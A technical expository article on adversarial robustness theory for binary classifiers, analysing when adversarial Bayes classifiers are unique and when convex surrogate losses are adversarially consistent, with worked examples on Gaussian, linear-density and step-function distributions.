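When two bell curves of equal width and weight have different centres, the usual convex losses are inconsistent from some radius onwards. If the curves share a centre but differ in width, these losses can be consistent at every radius. For a third distribution, whose densities are straight lines, they are inconsistent at exactly one radius. Frank found the optimal classifiers for the last two examples with the same four-step procedure.

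### Two bell curves with the same centre

Let both classes have Gaussian distributions centred at 0. Class −1 has weight 1 − λ and standard deviation σ0, and class +1 has weight λ and a smaller standard deviation σ1. Suppose the weighted density of class +1 has the higher peak, meaning λ/σ1 > (1 − λ)/σ0. Class +1 is then more likely near the centre and class −1 is more likely in both tails, so the ordinary Bayes classifier assigns +1 to an interval around 0.

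Under attack, a right endpoint b must satisfy p1(b − ε) = p0(b + ε). Taking logarithms turns this into a quadratic equation:

(s1 − s0)b² − 2(s1 + s0)εb + (s1 − s0)ε² + 2k = 0,

where s0 = 1/σ0², s1 = 1/σ1² and k = log((1 − λ)σ1/(λσ0)). Since class +1 has the higher peak, k is negative and the equation has two real solutions. The left-hand side is positive exactly when p0(b + ε) > p1(b − ε), which is when moving b to the right raises the robust error. The error therefore falls as b moves from the smaller solution to the larger one, and rises after that. Only the larger solution is a local minimum:

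b(ε) = [(s1 + s0)ε + √(4s0s1ε² − 2(s1 − s0)k)] / (s1 − s0).

By symmetry, the only possible left endpoint is −b(ε). This leaves five candidates: the interval (−b(ε), b(ε)), the half-lines (−b(ε), ∞) and (−∞, b(ε)), the whole line and the empty set.

Extending the interval to the right without limit gives the first half-line and changes the robust error by

∫ (p0(x + ε) − p1(x − ε)) dx, taken from b(ε) to ∞.

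This is positive because the integrand is positive everywhere beyond b(ε). The wider class has so much more of its mass in the tails that assigning a tail to class +1 always increases the robust error. The other half-line has the same error, and extending the interval in both directions, to the whole line, adds twice as much error. The interval therefore has lower robust error than either half-line or the whole line at every radius. The empty set has robust error λ and the whole line has 1 − λ, so if λ ≥ 1/2 the interval also has lower error than the empty set. Then, at every radius, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy and the hinge, logistic and exponential losses are adversarially consistent.

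With σ0 = 2, σ1 = 1 and equal weights, the formula becomes b(ε) = (5ε + 4√(ε² + 1.04))/3. The last column of the table shows how the ordinary Bayes classifier, (−1.36, 1.36), does under the same attack.

| ε | b(ε) | Lowest robust error | Ordinary error of the optimal interval | Robust error of (−1.36, 1.36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| 0.25 | 1.82 | 0.408 | 0.353 | 0.423 |
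| 0.5 | 2.35 | 0.455 | 0.389 | 0.519 |
| 1 | 3.57 | 0.494 | 0.463 | 0.741 |

At ε = 0.5, the ordinary Bayes classifier has a higher robust error than giving every point the same label, which has error 0.5. The optimal interval's error is below 0.5 at every radius, but the gap shrinks as ε grows and is only about 8 in a million at ε = 2. The lowest possible adversarial hinge risk is twice the lowest robust error, so at ε = 2 a function that is almost zero everywhere comes within about 0.00002 of the minimum risk. If its sign also changes rapidly, its robust error is 1. The hinge loss is still consistent here, but the surrogate risk must be even closer to the minimum to guarantee a robust error below 1.

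### Why the boundary moves so far

Between ε = 0 and ε = 0.5, the endpoint moves by 0.99, almost twice the radius. In all the other examples in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, the optimal boundary stays within ε of the ordinary Bayes boundary. Differentiating the endpoint equation explains the difference:

b′(ε) = (p1′ + p0′)/(p1′ − p0′),

with p1′ evaluated at b − ε and p0′ at b + ε. If one density rises and the other falls, the endpoint moves no faster than ε. Here both densities fall, so it moves faster. Its speed starts at 5/3 and approaches 3 as the radius grows.

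The distance affects accuracy on unattacked data. Frank shows that if a robust classifier and the ordinary Bayes classifier both consist of M intervals, their corresponding endpoints are at most ε apart, and the densities are at most K, then the two classifiers' ordinary errors differ by at most 4εMK. This bound doesn't apply to the bell curves with a common centre.

In *Adversarial Classification* (2020), Trillos and Murray start from the Bayes classifier and derive equations for how the boundary of an optimal classifier changes as ε increases from zero. This gives a candidate for the optimal classifier at small radii. Tracking the boundary can't show when an entirely different classifier achieves lower adversarial risk, which can happen even with two Gaussians.

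### A lighter class +1

Frank states that the interval is uniquely optimal at every radius for all weights that satisfy the peak condition, but this is wrong when λ < 1/2. The proof relies on the empty set having the same error as the whole line, which is true only for equal weights. The example in the paper on consistency uses equal weights, so the result is correct there. The calculations below are not in the published papers.

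For λ < 1/2, the empty set has robust error λ at every radius. The error of the optimal interval rises continuously from below λ at ε = 0 towards 1 − λ, which is above λ, so the two errors are equal at exactly one radius. The unique optimum is the interval below that radius and the empty set above it. Both are optimal at the radius itself, and they aren't equivalent because both labels have positive probability everywhere. The usual convex losses are consistent at every radius except this one.

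| Weight λ of class +1 (σ0 = 2, σ1 = 1) | Radius at which uniqueness fails | Worst limiting excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 or less | None | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.106 | 0.26 |
| 0.45 | 0.307 | 0.38 |
| 0.49 | 0.740 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 or more | None | 0 |

In the first row, class +1 no longer has the higher peak, so the empty set is optimal from the start. As λ approaches 1/2 from below, the radius of failure grows without limit.

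### A switch at a single radius

Frank's example of failure at one radius has densities simple enough for an exact calculation. On the interval [−1, 1],

p0(x) = (1 + x)/6 and p1(x) = (1 − x)/3,

and both densities are zero elsewhere. Class −1 has mass 1/3 and class +1 has mass 2/3. The densities cross at x = 1/3, so the ordinary Bayes classifier labels everything below 1/3 as +1, with error 2/9.

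The endpoint equations have one solution for a left endpoint, (1 − ε)/3, and one for a right endpoint, (1 + ε)/3. The second-order condition excludes the left endpoint, because p1 falls and p0 rises. The jumps in the densities at ±1 add no candidates. If an endpoint lies within ε of the edge of the data, every point between them is an error, so using a single label up to the edge is at least as good.

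For ε < 1/2, the remaining candidates are the empty set with error 2/3, the whole line with error 1/3, and the half-line that ends at b = (1 + ε)/3. The half-line misclassifies class −1 points below b + ε and class +1 points above b − ε:

R^ε((−∞, b)) = (1 + b + ε)²/12 + (1 − b + ε)²/6 = (4/27)(1 + ε)² + (2/27)(1 + ε)² = (2/9)(1 + ε)².

This equals 1/3 when (1 + ε)² = 3/2, so the half-line and the whole line tie only at ε = √(3/2) − 1, or about 0.2247. The half-line is uniquely optimal at smaller radii, and the whole line is uniquely optimal at larger radii.

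Just before the switch, the half-line ends at about 0.41 and leaves 30% of the interval [−1, 1] with label −1. Just after it, the optimal classifier gives none of the interval that label. With bell curves of equal width and slightly unequal weights, by contrast, the boundary moves to infinity as ε approaches the threshold. The half-line here continues to satisfy the first- and second-order conditions until ε reaches 1/2, so the switch can be found only by comparing total errors.

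The two optimal classifiers at the switch have the same robust error but different ordinary errors, 0.224 for the half-line and 0.333 for the whole line.

### The cost of the tie

Two different classifiers can both be optimal without harming consistency if they are equivalent, as in the earlier example with class −1 in the middle. Here, though, classifiers between the half-line and the whole line have higher error. As the threshold moves right from 0.41, the robust error rises from 1/3 to 0.367 at x = 1 − ε (about 0.775), then falls back to 1/3 once the threshold is ε beyond the data.

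As a result, consistency can fail even for simple step functions. (The calculations in the rest of this subsection are also new.) At the switching radius, let f_n equal 1 up to 0.41, 1/n between 0.41 and 0.775, and −1/n beyond that. Its adversarial hinge risk tends to the minimum, 2/3, but its robust error stays at 0.367, which is above the minimum robust error.

Other sequences have a larger limiting excess, up to 1/9, because the robust error from class −1 is 2/9 under the half-line and 1/3 under the whole line. Mixing the two labels finely above 0.41 attains this maximum. An attack then causes errors on all of class −1 and on the class +1 points above b − ε, for a total error of 4/9.

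A practitioner is unlikely to choose a radius of exactly √(3/2) − 1, where consistency fails, but nearby radii require very accurate minimisation of the hinge risk. At ε = 0.23, for example, the whole line is the unique optimum and the hinge loss is consistent. Yet a function that equals 1 up to the half-line's endpoint and alternates finely between tiny positive and negative values beyond it has a hinge risk only about 0.003 above the minimum. Its robust error is 0.445, compared with an optimum of 0.333.

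### The number of pieces can't rise

In both examples of a switch, the new optimal classifier is simpler than the old one. Frank proves that a larger radius never requires more pieces if the data have a density on the line, fill an interval, and have both labels with positive probability throughout it. Specifically, if ε1 < ε2 and we count only pieces that lie at least partly within reach of the data, a regular optimal classifier for ε2 has no more pieces labelled +1 than one for ε1, and no more labelled −1.

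The theorem needs one exception, which appears in Frank's supporting lemma but not in the theorem itself. If the empty set and the whole line are both optimal at ε1, they remain optimal at every larger radius. Choosing the empty set at ε1 and the whole line at ε2 then raises the number of +1 pieces from zero to one, while the total number of pieces stays at one.

The main step of the proof compares the benefit of a piece with its cost. Suppose that an optimal classifier at ε2 gives label +1 to an interval (a, b) well inside the data, with label −1 on both sides. Relabelling the interval as −1 can't lower the error, so

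∫ p0 dx from a − ε2 to b + ε2 ≤ ∫ p1 dx from a + ε2 to b − ε2.

The left-hand side is the mass of class −1 points that the adversary can move into the interval. The right-hand side is the mass of class +1 points that it can't move out. Replacing ε2 by ε1 shrinks the first range of integration and widens the second, so the right-hand side is strictly larger at the smaller radius. If the optimal classifier at ε1 gave label −1 to the whole neighbourhood of (a, b), relabelling the interval +1 would lower its error, which contradicts optimality. When (a, b) lies close to an endpoint of the classifier for ε1, Frank relabels a slightly shorter interval instead.

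So, apart from the exception above, no piece of the classifier for ε1 can contain an entire piece of the classifier for ε2 with the opposite label. Each +1 piece at ε2 must therefore overlap a +1 piece at ε1. Two +1 pieces at ε2 can't overlap the same +1 piece at ε1, because that piece would then contain a −1 piece at ε2 between them. This gives the inequality for label +1, and the same argument works for label −1.

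The theorem helps eliminate candidates without calculating their errors. In the example with straight-line densities, the whole line is the unique optimum just above the switch and has no −1 piece. By the theorem, none can appear at a larger radius, so the whole line remains optimal for ε ≥ 1/2.

The equally weighted bell curves of equal width show that limiting the number of pieces doesn't guarantee uniqueness. The limit also doesn't rule out switches between classifiers with the same number of pieces. Frank cites a result by Aiken and colleagues (2022) that allows for such switches. Under suitable assumptions, one can choose optimal classifiers that change abruptly only when pieces merge, a piece disappears, or an endpoint jumps.

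### Why unequal class masses help

Frank observed that uniqueness often fails at only a few radii when the class masses differ. A short proof, not in the published papers, explains part of this observation under the same assumptions as the theorem on the number of pieces.

Let w be the mass of the lighter class. The constant classifier that mislabels only this class has robust error w at every radius. Suppose it is optimal at ε1, and some classifier with an endpoint inside the data is also optimal at a larger radius ε2, where its error must then be w. At ε1 the adversary can reach that endpoint from fewer data points, so the second classifier's error is strictly below w, which contradicts the optimality of the constant classifier at ε1. The other constant classifier can't tie either, because its error is 1 − w, which is greater than w.

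When the masses are unequal, a constant classifier that becomes optimal is therefore the unique optimum at every larger radius, so uniqueness cannot fail at every radius beyond some threshold. With equal masses, the empty set and the whole line both have error 1/2, so once one is optimal the other is too, and uniqueness fails from then on. The equally weighted bell curves with a common centre avoid this because neither constant classifier ever becomes optimal.

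The proof doesn't cover radii at which every optimal classifier uses both labels. Two such classifiers can tie whatever the class masses are.

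## A sudden jump in label probability: failure at every positive radius

Apart from identical classes, the usual convex losses have been consistent at small enough radii in every example so far. Frank gives an example in which they are inconsistent at every positive radius, even though the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique. In it, x is uniform on [−1, 1], and label +1 has probability η(x) = 1/4 for x ≤ 0 and 3/4 for x > 0. Class −1 therefore has density 3/8 to the left of 0 and 1/8 to the right, and class +1 has the reverse, so each class has mass 1/2. Since η is never 1/2, the ordinary Bayes classifier (0, ∞) is unique, with error 1/4.

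### A whole band of optimal thresholds

Consider the half-line (y, ∞) with y between −ε and ε. Its errors are the class +1 points below y + ε and the class −1 points above y − ε, so

R^ε((y, ∞)) = [1/8 + (3/8)(y + ε)] + [1/8 + (3/8)(ε − y)] = 1/4 + 3ε/4.

The threshold y cancels, so both sides of the endpoint equation p1(a + ε) = p0(a − ε) equal 3/8 throughout the band from −ε to ε.

Right endpoints in the band also satisfy their equation, because both densities in it equal 1/8. The second-order conditions don't exclude any of these endpoints, since all the derivatives are zero. But the endpoints of a regular set are more than 2ε apart, so at most one fits in the band, which leaves only half-lines and the two constant classifiers as candidates. A half-line that points left has robust error 3/4 + ε/4, which is too high. The constant classifiers have error 1/2, which equals 1/4 + 3ε/4 at ε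 = 1/3.

So every half-line (y, ∞) with |y| ≤ ε is optimal for ε ≤ 1/3, and ∅ and ℝ are optimal for ε ≥ 1/3. No two of these classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy, because both labels have positive probability throughout the interval. By the consistency theorem, the hinge, logistic and exponential losses are inconsistent at every ε > 0.

Up to ε = 1/3, the ordinary Bayes classifier is one of the optimal robust classifiers, so optimal robustness is possible without losing ordinary accuracy. Other choices from the band have higher ordinary error. The error of (y, ∞) is 1/4 + |y|/4, which is 0.275 at y = ±0.1.

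### The attack that creates the ties

No point in the data has evenly split labels, so the adversary must create such points. The following attack, which is not in the published papers, is optimal for ε ≤ 1/3. The table gives the moves for class −1, and the moves for class +1 are their mirror image.

| Class −1 points | Mass | Where they go |
|---|---|---|
| From −1 to −2ε | (3/8)(1 − 2ε) | Stretched evenly over −1 to −ε |
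| From −2ε to 0 | 3ε/4 | Shifted right by ε, onto −ε to ε |
| From 0 to 1 | 1/8 | Squeezed evenly into ε to 1 |

No point moves further than ε. Both classes now have density 3/8 between −ε and ε, so η* is 1/2 there and the tied region has mass 3ε/2. To the left of the band there is a mass of 1/8 from class +1 and (3/8)(1 − 2ε) from class −1, both spread evenly, which gives

η* = 1/(4 − 6ε).

To the right of the band, η* is 1 minus this value.

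For ε ≤ 1/3, class +1 is the minority on the left and class −1 is the minority on the right. The best classifier for the moved data misclassifies both minorities, which have total mass 1/4, and half of the tied mass. Its error, 1/4 + 3ε/4, equals the robust error of the half-lines, so the attack and the half-lines are both optimal. At ε = 1/3, η* reaches 1/2 outside the band as well, so all the moved data are tied. This attack is also available at every larger radius and forces an error of 1/2 there.

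Every optimal attack produces ties in the band. By complementary slackness, P0*((y, ∞)) must equal P0((y, ∞)^ε) for both y = −ε and y = ε, so every optimal attack moves a class −1 mass of 3ε/4 into the band. The same holds for class +1. Since one of these optimal classifiers labels the band +1 and the other labels it −1, both labels must be equally good there.

The worst limiting excess error is half the tied mass, which is 3ε/4 for ε < 1/3. It approaches 1/4 as ε rises towards 1/3, then jumps to 1/2 when the rest of the data become tied.

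### Which functions fail

Let a be the best prediction to the right of the band, where η* = 1 − 1/(4 − 6ε). As in Frank's general construction, the function equal to −a below −ε, 0 in the band and a above ε minimises the adversarial surrogate risk of a convex loss. Replacing 0 by any pattern of 1/n and −1/n gives a minimising sequence, and the pattern determines whether that sequence also minimises the adversarial classification risk.

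A short calculation gives the robust error for any pattern when ε ≤ 1/3. Let l be the lowest point labelled +1 and u the highest point labelled −1. The adversary can turn every class −1 point above l − ε into an error, and every class +1 point below u + ε, so

R^ε = 1/4 + 3ε/4 + (3/8)(u − l).

For a half-line, u = l and the excess is zero. Otherwise the excess depends only on the distance between l and u, not on how often the labels alternate between them. At ε = 0.1, the minimum robust error is 0.325.

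| Points labelled +1 | l | u | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |
| x > 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| x = 0 and x > 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3625 |
| x = −0.1 and x > 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Rationals from −0.1 to 0.1, and x > 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 |

A single extra positive point at the left end of the band is enough to reach the largest possible excess, 0.075, which fine alternation also reaches. With the hinge loss, the functions with an extra positive point at 0 have surrogate risk 0.65 + 0.075/n, where 0.65 is the minimum. At n = 100, their surrogate risk is only 0.00075 above its minimum, but their robust error is 0.0375 above its own.

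When ε < 1/3, training that could only produce increasing functions would be consistent on these data. A minimising sequence must be clearly negative on almost all of the moved data to the left of the band and clearly positive on almost all of it to the right. An increasing function crosses zero at most once, from negative to positive, so the crossing points of such a sequence must approach the band, where every threshold is optimal.

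This differs from the equally weighted bell curves, where the increasing functions tanh(x)/n failed. There all the moved data were tied, so the surrogate risk did not constrain where the function crossed zero. The same happens here once ε reaches 1/3. At ε = 0.4, the functions x/n drive the surrogate risk to its minimum, but their robust error is 0.55, while the optimum is 0.5.

### What breaks the tie

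All the half-lines tie because the density of class +1 just to the right of 0 equals the density of class −1 just to the left. The variants below, which are not in Frank's papers, change this balance or the shape of the jump.

Suppose that label +1 has probability 0.8 instead of 0.75 on the right. Its density there rises to 0.4, while class −1 still has density 0.375 on the left. Moving the threshold left by a distance t within the band now lowers the robust error by 0.025t. Moving it further left below −ε raises the error, so the best threshold is −ε. This threshold has robust error 0.225 + 0.75ε and is the unique optimum for ε < 1/3. Labelling everything +1 has error 0.475 and is the unique optimum for ε > 1/3. The two tie only at ε = 1/3, so consistency now fails at a single radius instead of at every positive radius. Putting slightly more of the data on one side of 0, while keeping the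 original label probabilities, also breaks the tie within the band.

The failure at all radii depends on an exact balance, but a near balance still makes the surrogate risk hard to interpret. With the probability at 0.8 and ε = 0.1, η* is about 0.516 in the band after the attack. A function that alternates finely between tiny positive and negative values in the band has robust error 0.38, compared with an optimum of 0.30. Its hinge risk can come within about 0.005 of the minimum, and its logistic risk within about 0.00008 if its predictions outside the band are the best ones for that loss.

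Replacing the jump with a gradual rise prevents failure only up to a certain radius. Suppose x is still uniform, but the probability of label +1 rises linearly from 1/4 at −w to 3/4 at w, with w < 1/3. For ε ≤ w, the half-line (0, ∞) is the unique optimum, so failure does not occur. For ε between w and 1/3, every half-line that starts within ε − w of 0 is optimal, because the adversary can reach across the whole slope. The worst limiting excess is 3(ε − w)/4.

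In her paper on consistency, Frank expresses the hope that if the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique and the data are regular enough, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy at small radii. The smoothed example fits this, and the original example shows that uniqueness of the ordinary Bayes classifier alone isn't enough.

### Labels far from even odds

Learning theorists often exclude hard data by requiring the label probabilities to stay away from 1/2. *Massart's condition* requires a constant α > 0 such that |η − 1/2| ≥ α at almost every data point. Massart and Nédélec showed that learning from such data takes fewer samples. Frank's example satisfies the condition with α = 1/4, but the usual convex losses are still not adversarially consistent for it.

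Convex losses fail here because consistency depends on the labels after the attack. Every optimal attack on these data creates a region of positive mass where both labels are equally likely, so, as Frank notes, no optimal attack satisfies Massart's condition.

A gap between the two halves of the data can preserve the condition. In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank moves each half outwards by δ, so that x is uniform on [−1 − δ, −δ] and [δ, 1 + δ], with the same label probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. For ε ≤ δ, an attack does not increase the error of a classifier that changes its label at 0, so an optimal attack can leave the data unchanged. The label probabilities stay at 1/4 and 3/4, and the usual convex losses are consistent.

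The protection ends once ε exceeds δ, because the adversary can then move points from both halves into the gap and make them overlap. Repeating the calculation above with ε − δ in place of ε shows that every half-line starting within ε − δ of 0 is optimal, as long as ε − δ ≤ 1/3. This extension is also new. The table compares the variants at ε = 0.1.

| Data | Optimal half-lines start | Lowest robust error | Worst limiting excess |
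|---|---|---|---|
| Jump from 1/4 to 3/4 | From −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.075 |
| Jump from 1/4 to 0.8 | At −0.1 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Slope with w = 0.05 | From −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.0375 |
| Gap with δ = 0.05 | From −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.2875 | 0.0375 |
| Gap with δ = 0.1 | At 0 | 0.250 | 0 |

Massart's condition isn't necessary for consistency either. Two bell curves with different centres violate it because η passes continuously through 1/2, but the usual convex losses are consistent on them at small radii. Frank leaves open which properties of the original data guarantee that the condition holds after the attack.

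### Moving the threshold

Non-convex losses avoid the failure, but so does changing the threshold that turns the function into a classifier. In the example, the harmful functions take the values 1/n and −1/n in the band and values of fixed size outside it. Setting the threshold slightly above 1/n instead of at zero gives the half-line from ε, and setting it slightly below −1/n gives the half-line from −ε, both of which are optimal.

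Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, prove that some threshold works in this way for every data distribution in their setting. They start by writing the loss as an integral of its slope, φ(u) = ∫ −φ′(t) dt from u to ∞. The adversarial surrogate risk then becomes an integral over all possible thresholds t:

R_φ^ε(f) = ∫ [ −φ′(t) P1({f ≤ t}^ε) − φ′(−t) P0({f > t}^ε) ] dt.

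The expression in brackets is the robust error of the classifier {f > t}, with different weights on the two classes. At t = 0 the weights are equal. An exact minimiser of the surrogate risk is optimal at every threshold for the corresponding weights, so thresholding it at zero gives an optimal robust classifier. A function whose surrogate risk is only close to the minimum can do badly on a narrow range of thresholds, because that range contributes little to the integral. The harmful functions above do badly only for t between −1/n and 1/n.

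To turn this into a bound, let m be the lowest possible robust error and M the robust error of f at its best threshold. At each t, the weighted error of f is at least −φ′(|t|)M, while the lowest possible weighted error is at most −φ′(−|t|)m. Integrating the difference over the thresholds where it is positive gives

R_φ^ε(f) − min R_φ^ε ≥ 2(m + M)[φ(0) − C_φ*(M/(m + M))].

If M is well above m, the label probability M/(m + M) is well above 1/2 and the right-hand side is large. For the logistic loss, the result simplifies to

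M − m ≤ 1.22 √(R_φ^ε(f) − min R_φ^ε).

So if the adversarial logistic risk is within 0.0001 of its minimum, some threshold gives a robust error within about 0.012 of the optimum. There is no such guarantee at threshold zero, as Li and Telgarsky confirm with an example of two data points that the adversary can interchange, each with evenly split labels.

### Choosing the threshold

The theorem guarantees that a good threshold exists but gives no rule for finding it. In practice, one would have to use a strong attack to estimate the robust error at several thresholds on held-out data. The following calculations, which are not in the published papers, show that a threshold fixed in advance works in some cases.

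With the logistic loss, a positive threshold t gives class −1 errors e^t times the weight of class +1 errors. On Frank's data, this breaks the tie in favour of the half-line starting at ε. For ε < 1/3, thresholding any minimising sequence at a fixed t between 0 and log(3 − 6ε) therefore gives classifiers whose robust error tends to the optimum. At ε = 0.1, the upper limit for t is about 0.88.

The same threshold, t = 0.1, can be wrong for other data. In the variant with probability 0.8, the best logistic prediction in the band is about 0.065, so this threshold labels the whole band −1 and gives a robust error of 0.305 instead of 0.300. A threshold of zero would have been correct for this variant in the limit.

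With the hinge loss, no fixed threshold between −1 and 1 is safe even on Frank's original data. Every constant value between −1 and 1 is optimal in the band for this loss, so a minimising sequence can alternate between 0.1 + 1/n and 0.1 − 1/n there. Cutting it at 0.1 then causes the same failure as before. But the weights for the hinge loss are equal at all thresholds between −1 and 1, and its minimum risk is 2 min R^ε. It follows that

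average of R^ε({f > t}) − min R^ε over t from −1 to 1 ≤ ½ (R_φ^ε(f) − min R_φ^ε).

Choosing t at random from this interval therefore gives a small expected excess whenever the hinge risk is close to its minimum. For the finely alternating functions at ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the hinge risk is 0.0015 above its minimum. 1% of the thresholds are bad, each with an excess of 0.075, so the average excess is 0.00075, which equals the bound.

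The published theorem doesn't cover the hinge loss, because it requires the loss to have a continuous derivative. It also assumes binary labels and a bounded domain that the adversary can't leave, which excludes bell curves with infinite tails. But it doesn't require the data distribution to have a density, and it allows more general perturbations than balls of a fixed radius.

Li and Telgarsky also study whether training can reach the minimum surrogate risk. They consider networks with one hidden layer, trained with the logistic loss against an idealised attack that always finds the worst perturbation. Training stops early, while the weights are still close to their random initial values. With n training points, about √n hidden units, up to n steps of gradient descent and suitable scaling, the adversarial logistic risk converges to the lowest value that any function can achieve. The trained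 networks then form a minimising sequence, which is what the consistency theorem addresses. On Frank's data, convergence of the logistic risk alone doesn't guarantee that cutting these networks at zero gives an optimal robust classifier, but the threshold theorem guarantees that some cut comes arbitrarily close to optimal as n grows.

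## Higher dimensions and data without a density

Frank's consistency theorem and her tests for uniqueness hold in any number of dimensions, provided the data have a density. The four-step procedure for finding every optimal classifier works only in one dimension. In higher dimensions, one usually has to find an optimal attack by other means. For data concentrated on isolated points, the definition of uniqueness has to change.

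### What fails above one dimension

In one dimension, one can replace any adversarial Bayes classifier with an equivalent one whose pieces and gaps are all longer than 2ε. In higher dimensions, the corresponding property would be that each boundary point touches one ball of radius ε inside the classifier and another outside it. Frank cites an example by Bungert, Trillos and Murray of a distribution for which no adversarial Bayes classifier has this property.

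Frank proves that every adversarial Bayes classifier A is equivalent up to degeneracy to a union of balls of radius ε, and also to a classifier whose complement is such a union, though these two classifiers may be different. To prove the first claim, let A₁ be the union of all ε-balls that fit inside A. A class +1 point is classified correctly under every perturbation exactly when the ε-ball around it lies in A, and every such ball also lies in A₁. The error from class +1 is therefore the same for both sets. The error from class −1 can't be higher for A₁, because A₁ is contained in A, and it can't be lower, because A is optimal. Any set between A₁ and A has these same errors, so A₁ and A are equivalent up to degeneracy. Frank's proof relies on a corollary that assumes a density, but this argument doesn't need one.

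Two discs of radius ε that touch in the plane show why the two sides can conflict. Their union consists of ε-balls, but no disc of radius ε fits into the corners above and below the point of contact. Filling those corners creates a neck about 1.46ε wide, which is too narrow to contain a disc of radius ε.

### Curved boundaries

Trillos and Murray derived the higher-dimensional version of the endpoint equation in *Adversarial Classification*. Let ν be the outward unit normal at a boundary point x, and let κ₁, …, κ_{d−1} be the principal curvatures there, which are positive for a ball. Under the Euclidean norm, a sufficiently smooth optimal boundary satisfies

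p1(x − εν) ∏(1 − εκ_i) = p0(x + εν) ∏(1 + εκ_i).

Moving the boundary outwards changes the errors on two parallel surfaces, one at distance ε inside it and one at distance ε outside. The products correct for the difference in area between these surfaces. Around a ball, the outer surface is larger, so curvature tends to move the boundary inwards where it bulges outwards.

In their example, x is uniform on the unit ball and label +1 has probability 1 − |x|, so the ordinary Bayes classifier is the ball of radius 1/2. Trillos and Murray look for the best robust classifier among balls around the origin, and the radius r must satisfy

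(r + ε)^d = (1 − r + ε)(r − ε)^(d−1).

For small ε this gives r ≈ 1/2 − (d − 1)ε, so in 100 dimensions the boundary initially moves 99 times as fast as ε grows.

They assume that the best classifier is a ball. The following argument, which is not in the published papers, justifies this assumption and determines when uniqueness holds. Suppose both densities depend only on |x| and the norm is Euclidean. If a classifier also depends only on |x|, its robust error equals that of a classifier on the line, applied to the distribution of |x|. An adversary who moves points only along lines through the origin can force every classifier in R^d to have at least the smallest robust error possible on the line. By the minimax theorem, some classifier that depends only on |x| attains this error and is therefore optimal. An optimal attack without ties on the line gives one in R^d, and two optimal classifiers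 on the line with different errors from class −1 give two in R^d. Uniqueness therefore holds in R^d exactly when it holds on the line, so the four-step procedure applies again.

In the plane, the procedure gives a disc of radius

r = (1 + √(1 − 8ε − 16ε²))/4

as the unique optimum up to ε ≈ 0.089, and the empty set, with robust error 1/3, from there on. The usual convex losses fail only at the radius where the two tie, with a worst limiting excess of about 0.057.

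### Small perturbation radii

At small radii, the one-dimensional theorem of Trillos and Murray gives one optimal classifier but doesn't show that there are no others.

On a bounded interval, the four-step procedure closes this gap, which is also a new step. Suppose the densities have continuous derivatives on the interval and are equal only at finitely many interior points, where their slopes differ. As ε tends to zero, every solution of the endpoint equations approaches one of these crossings, and only one solution near each crossing also satisfies the second-order condition. Leaving out a crossing would raise a classifier's ordinary error above the minimum by an amount that doesn't shrink with ε. So only one regular set can be optimal when ε is small enough, which confirms, in this case, Frank's hope that uniqueness holds at small radii for regular data.

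*Adversarial Classification* has only a conditional result in higher dimensions. The result requires the densities to have bounded second derivatives and their difference to change at no less than a fixed rate across the whole Bayes boundary. It also requires the equation that describes how the boundary moves with ε to have a twice-differentiable solution. Trillos and Murray suspected that such a solution exists at small radii but did not prove it.

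Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, bound the distance between every adversarial Bayes classifier and the Bayes classifier without assuming that the adversarial classifier's boundary is smooth. They assume that the densities are continuous and that their sum is positive everywhere. Near the Bayes boundary, they also assume that the densities are Lipschitz, meaning that their slopes are bounded, and that the difference between the densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Within any bounded region, the distance between the classifiers is then at most proportional to √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and to ε if it is smooth. An earlier estimate by Morris and Murray had the rate ε^(1/(d+2)). For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the earlier rate gives 0.68,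 while the new rates give 0.1 with corners and 0.01 without.

This also limits how badly a convex loss can fail, although Morris and colleagues don't discuss convex losses. Their theorem also applies with the labels swapped, so two optimal classifiers can disagree only in a thin band around the Bayes boundary. The worst limiting excess, P0(A_max^ε) − P0(A_min^ε), is therefore at most the mass of a slightly wider band plus the mass of the data outside the bounded region. If the Bayes boundary is smooth, the mass of the band shrinks in proportion to ε.

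None of this proves uniqueness above one dimension, which Frank lists as an open question. In 2026, Morris and colleagues still described the regularity of optimal robust classifiers as not well understood in general.

### Bell curves in many dimensions

For some distributions, a good guess at the optimal attack is enough. Suppose each class has weight 1/2 and a Gaussian distribution in R^d, with means μ0 and μ1 and standard deviation σ in every direction, and the adversary uses the Euclidean norm. Let h be half the distance between the means, m their midpoint, and u the unit vector pointing from μ0 to μ1. The calculation below applies Frank's optimal-attack test but does not appear in her papers.

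For ε < h, let the adversary shift all of class −1 by εu and all of class +1 by −εu. On the moved data,

log(η*/(1 − η*)) = 2(h − ε) u·(x − m)/σ².

This is zero only on the plane through m perpendicular to u, which has probability zero. The best classifier for the moved data is the half-space where u·(x − m) > 0, with error Φ((ε − h)/σ). As on the line, this error equals the half-space's robust error on the original data, so the attack and the half-space are both optimal. Since ties have probability zero under this attack, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

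Once ε reaches h, the adversary can make the two classes coincide, and uniqueness fails. The threshold for the usual convex losses is therefore half the distance between the means, in any dimension.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) computed optimal classifiers in several dimensions. They used the same kind of matching as Pydi and Jog, pairing points of opposite classes that lie at most 2ε apart. When the two classes have equal weight, the lowest robust error is half the largest share of each class that can be matched this way. Frank leaves open whether the method can find all the optimal classifiers.

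For the Gaussians with σ = 1, h = 1 and ε = 0.5, the best matching covers 62% of each class, but it does not determine whether the moved data contain ties. If the adversary moves each matched pair to its midpoint and leaves the other points alone, the attack is optimal but 30% of the moved data are tied. If the adversary also shifts the unmatched points by ε, the ties disappear.

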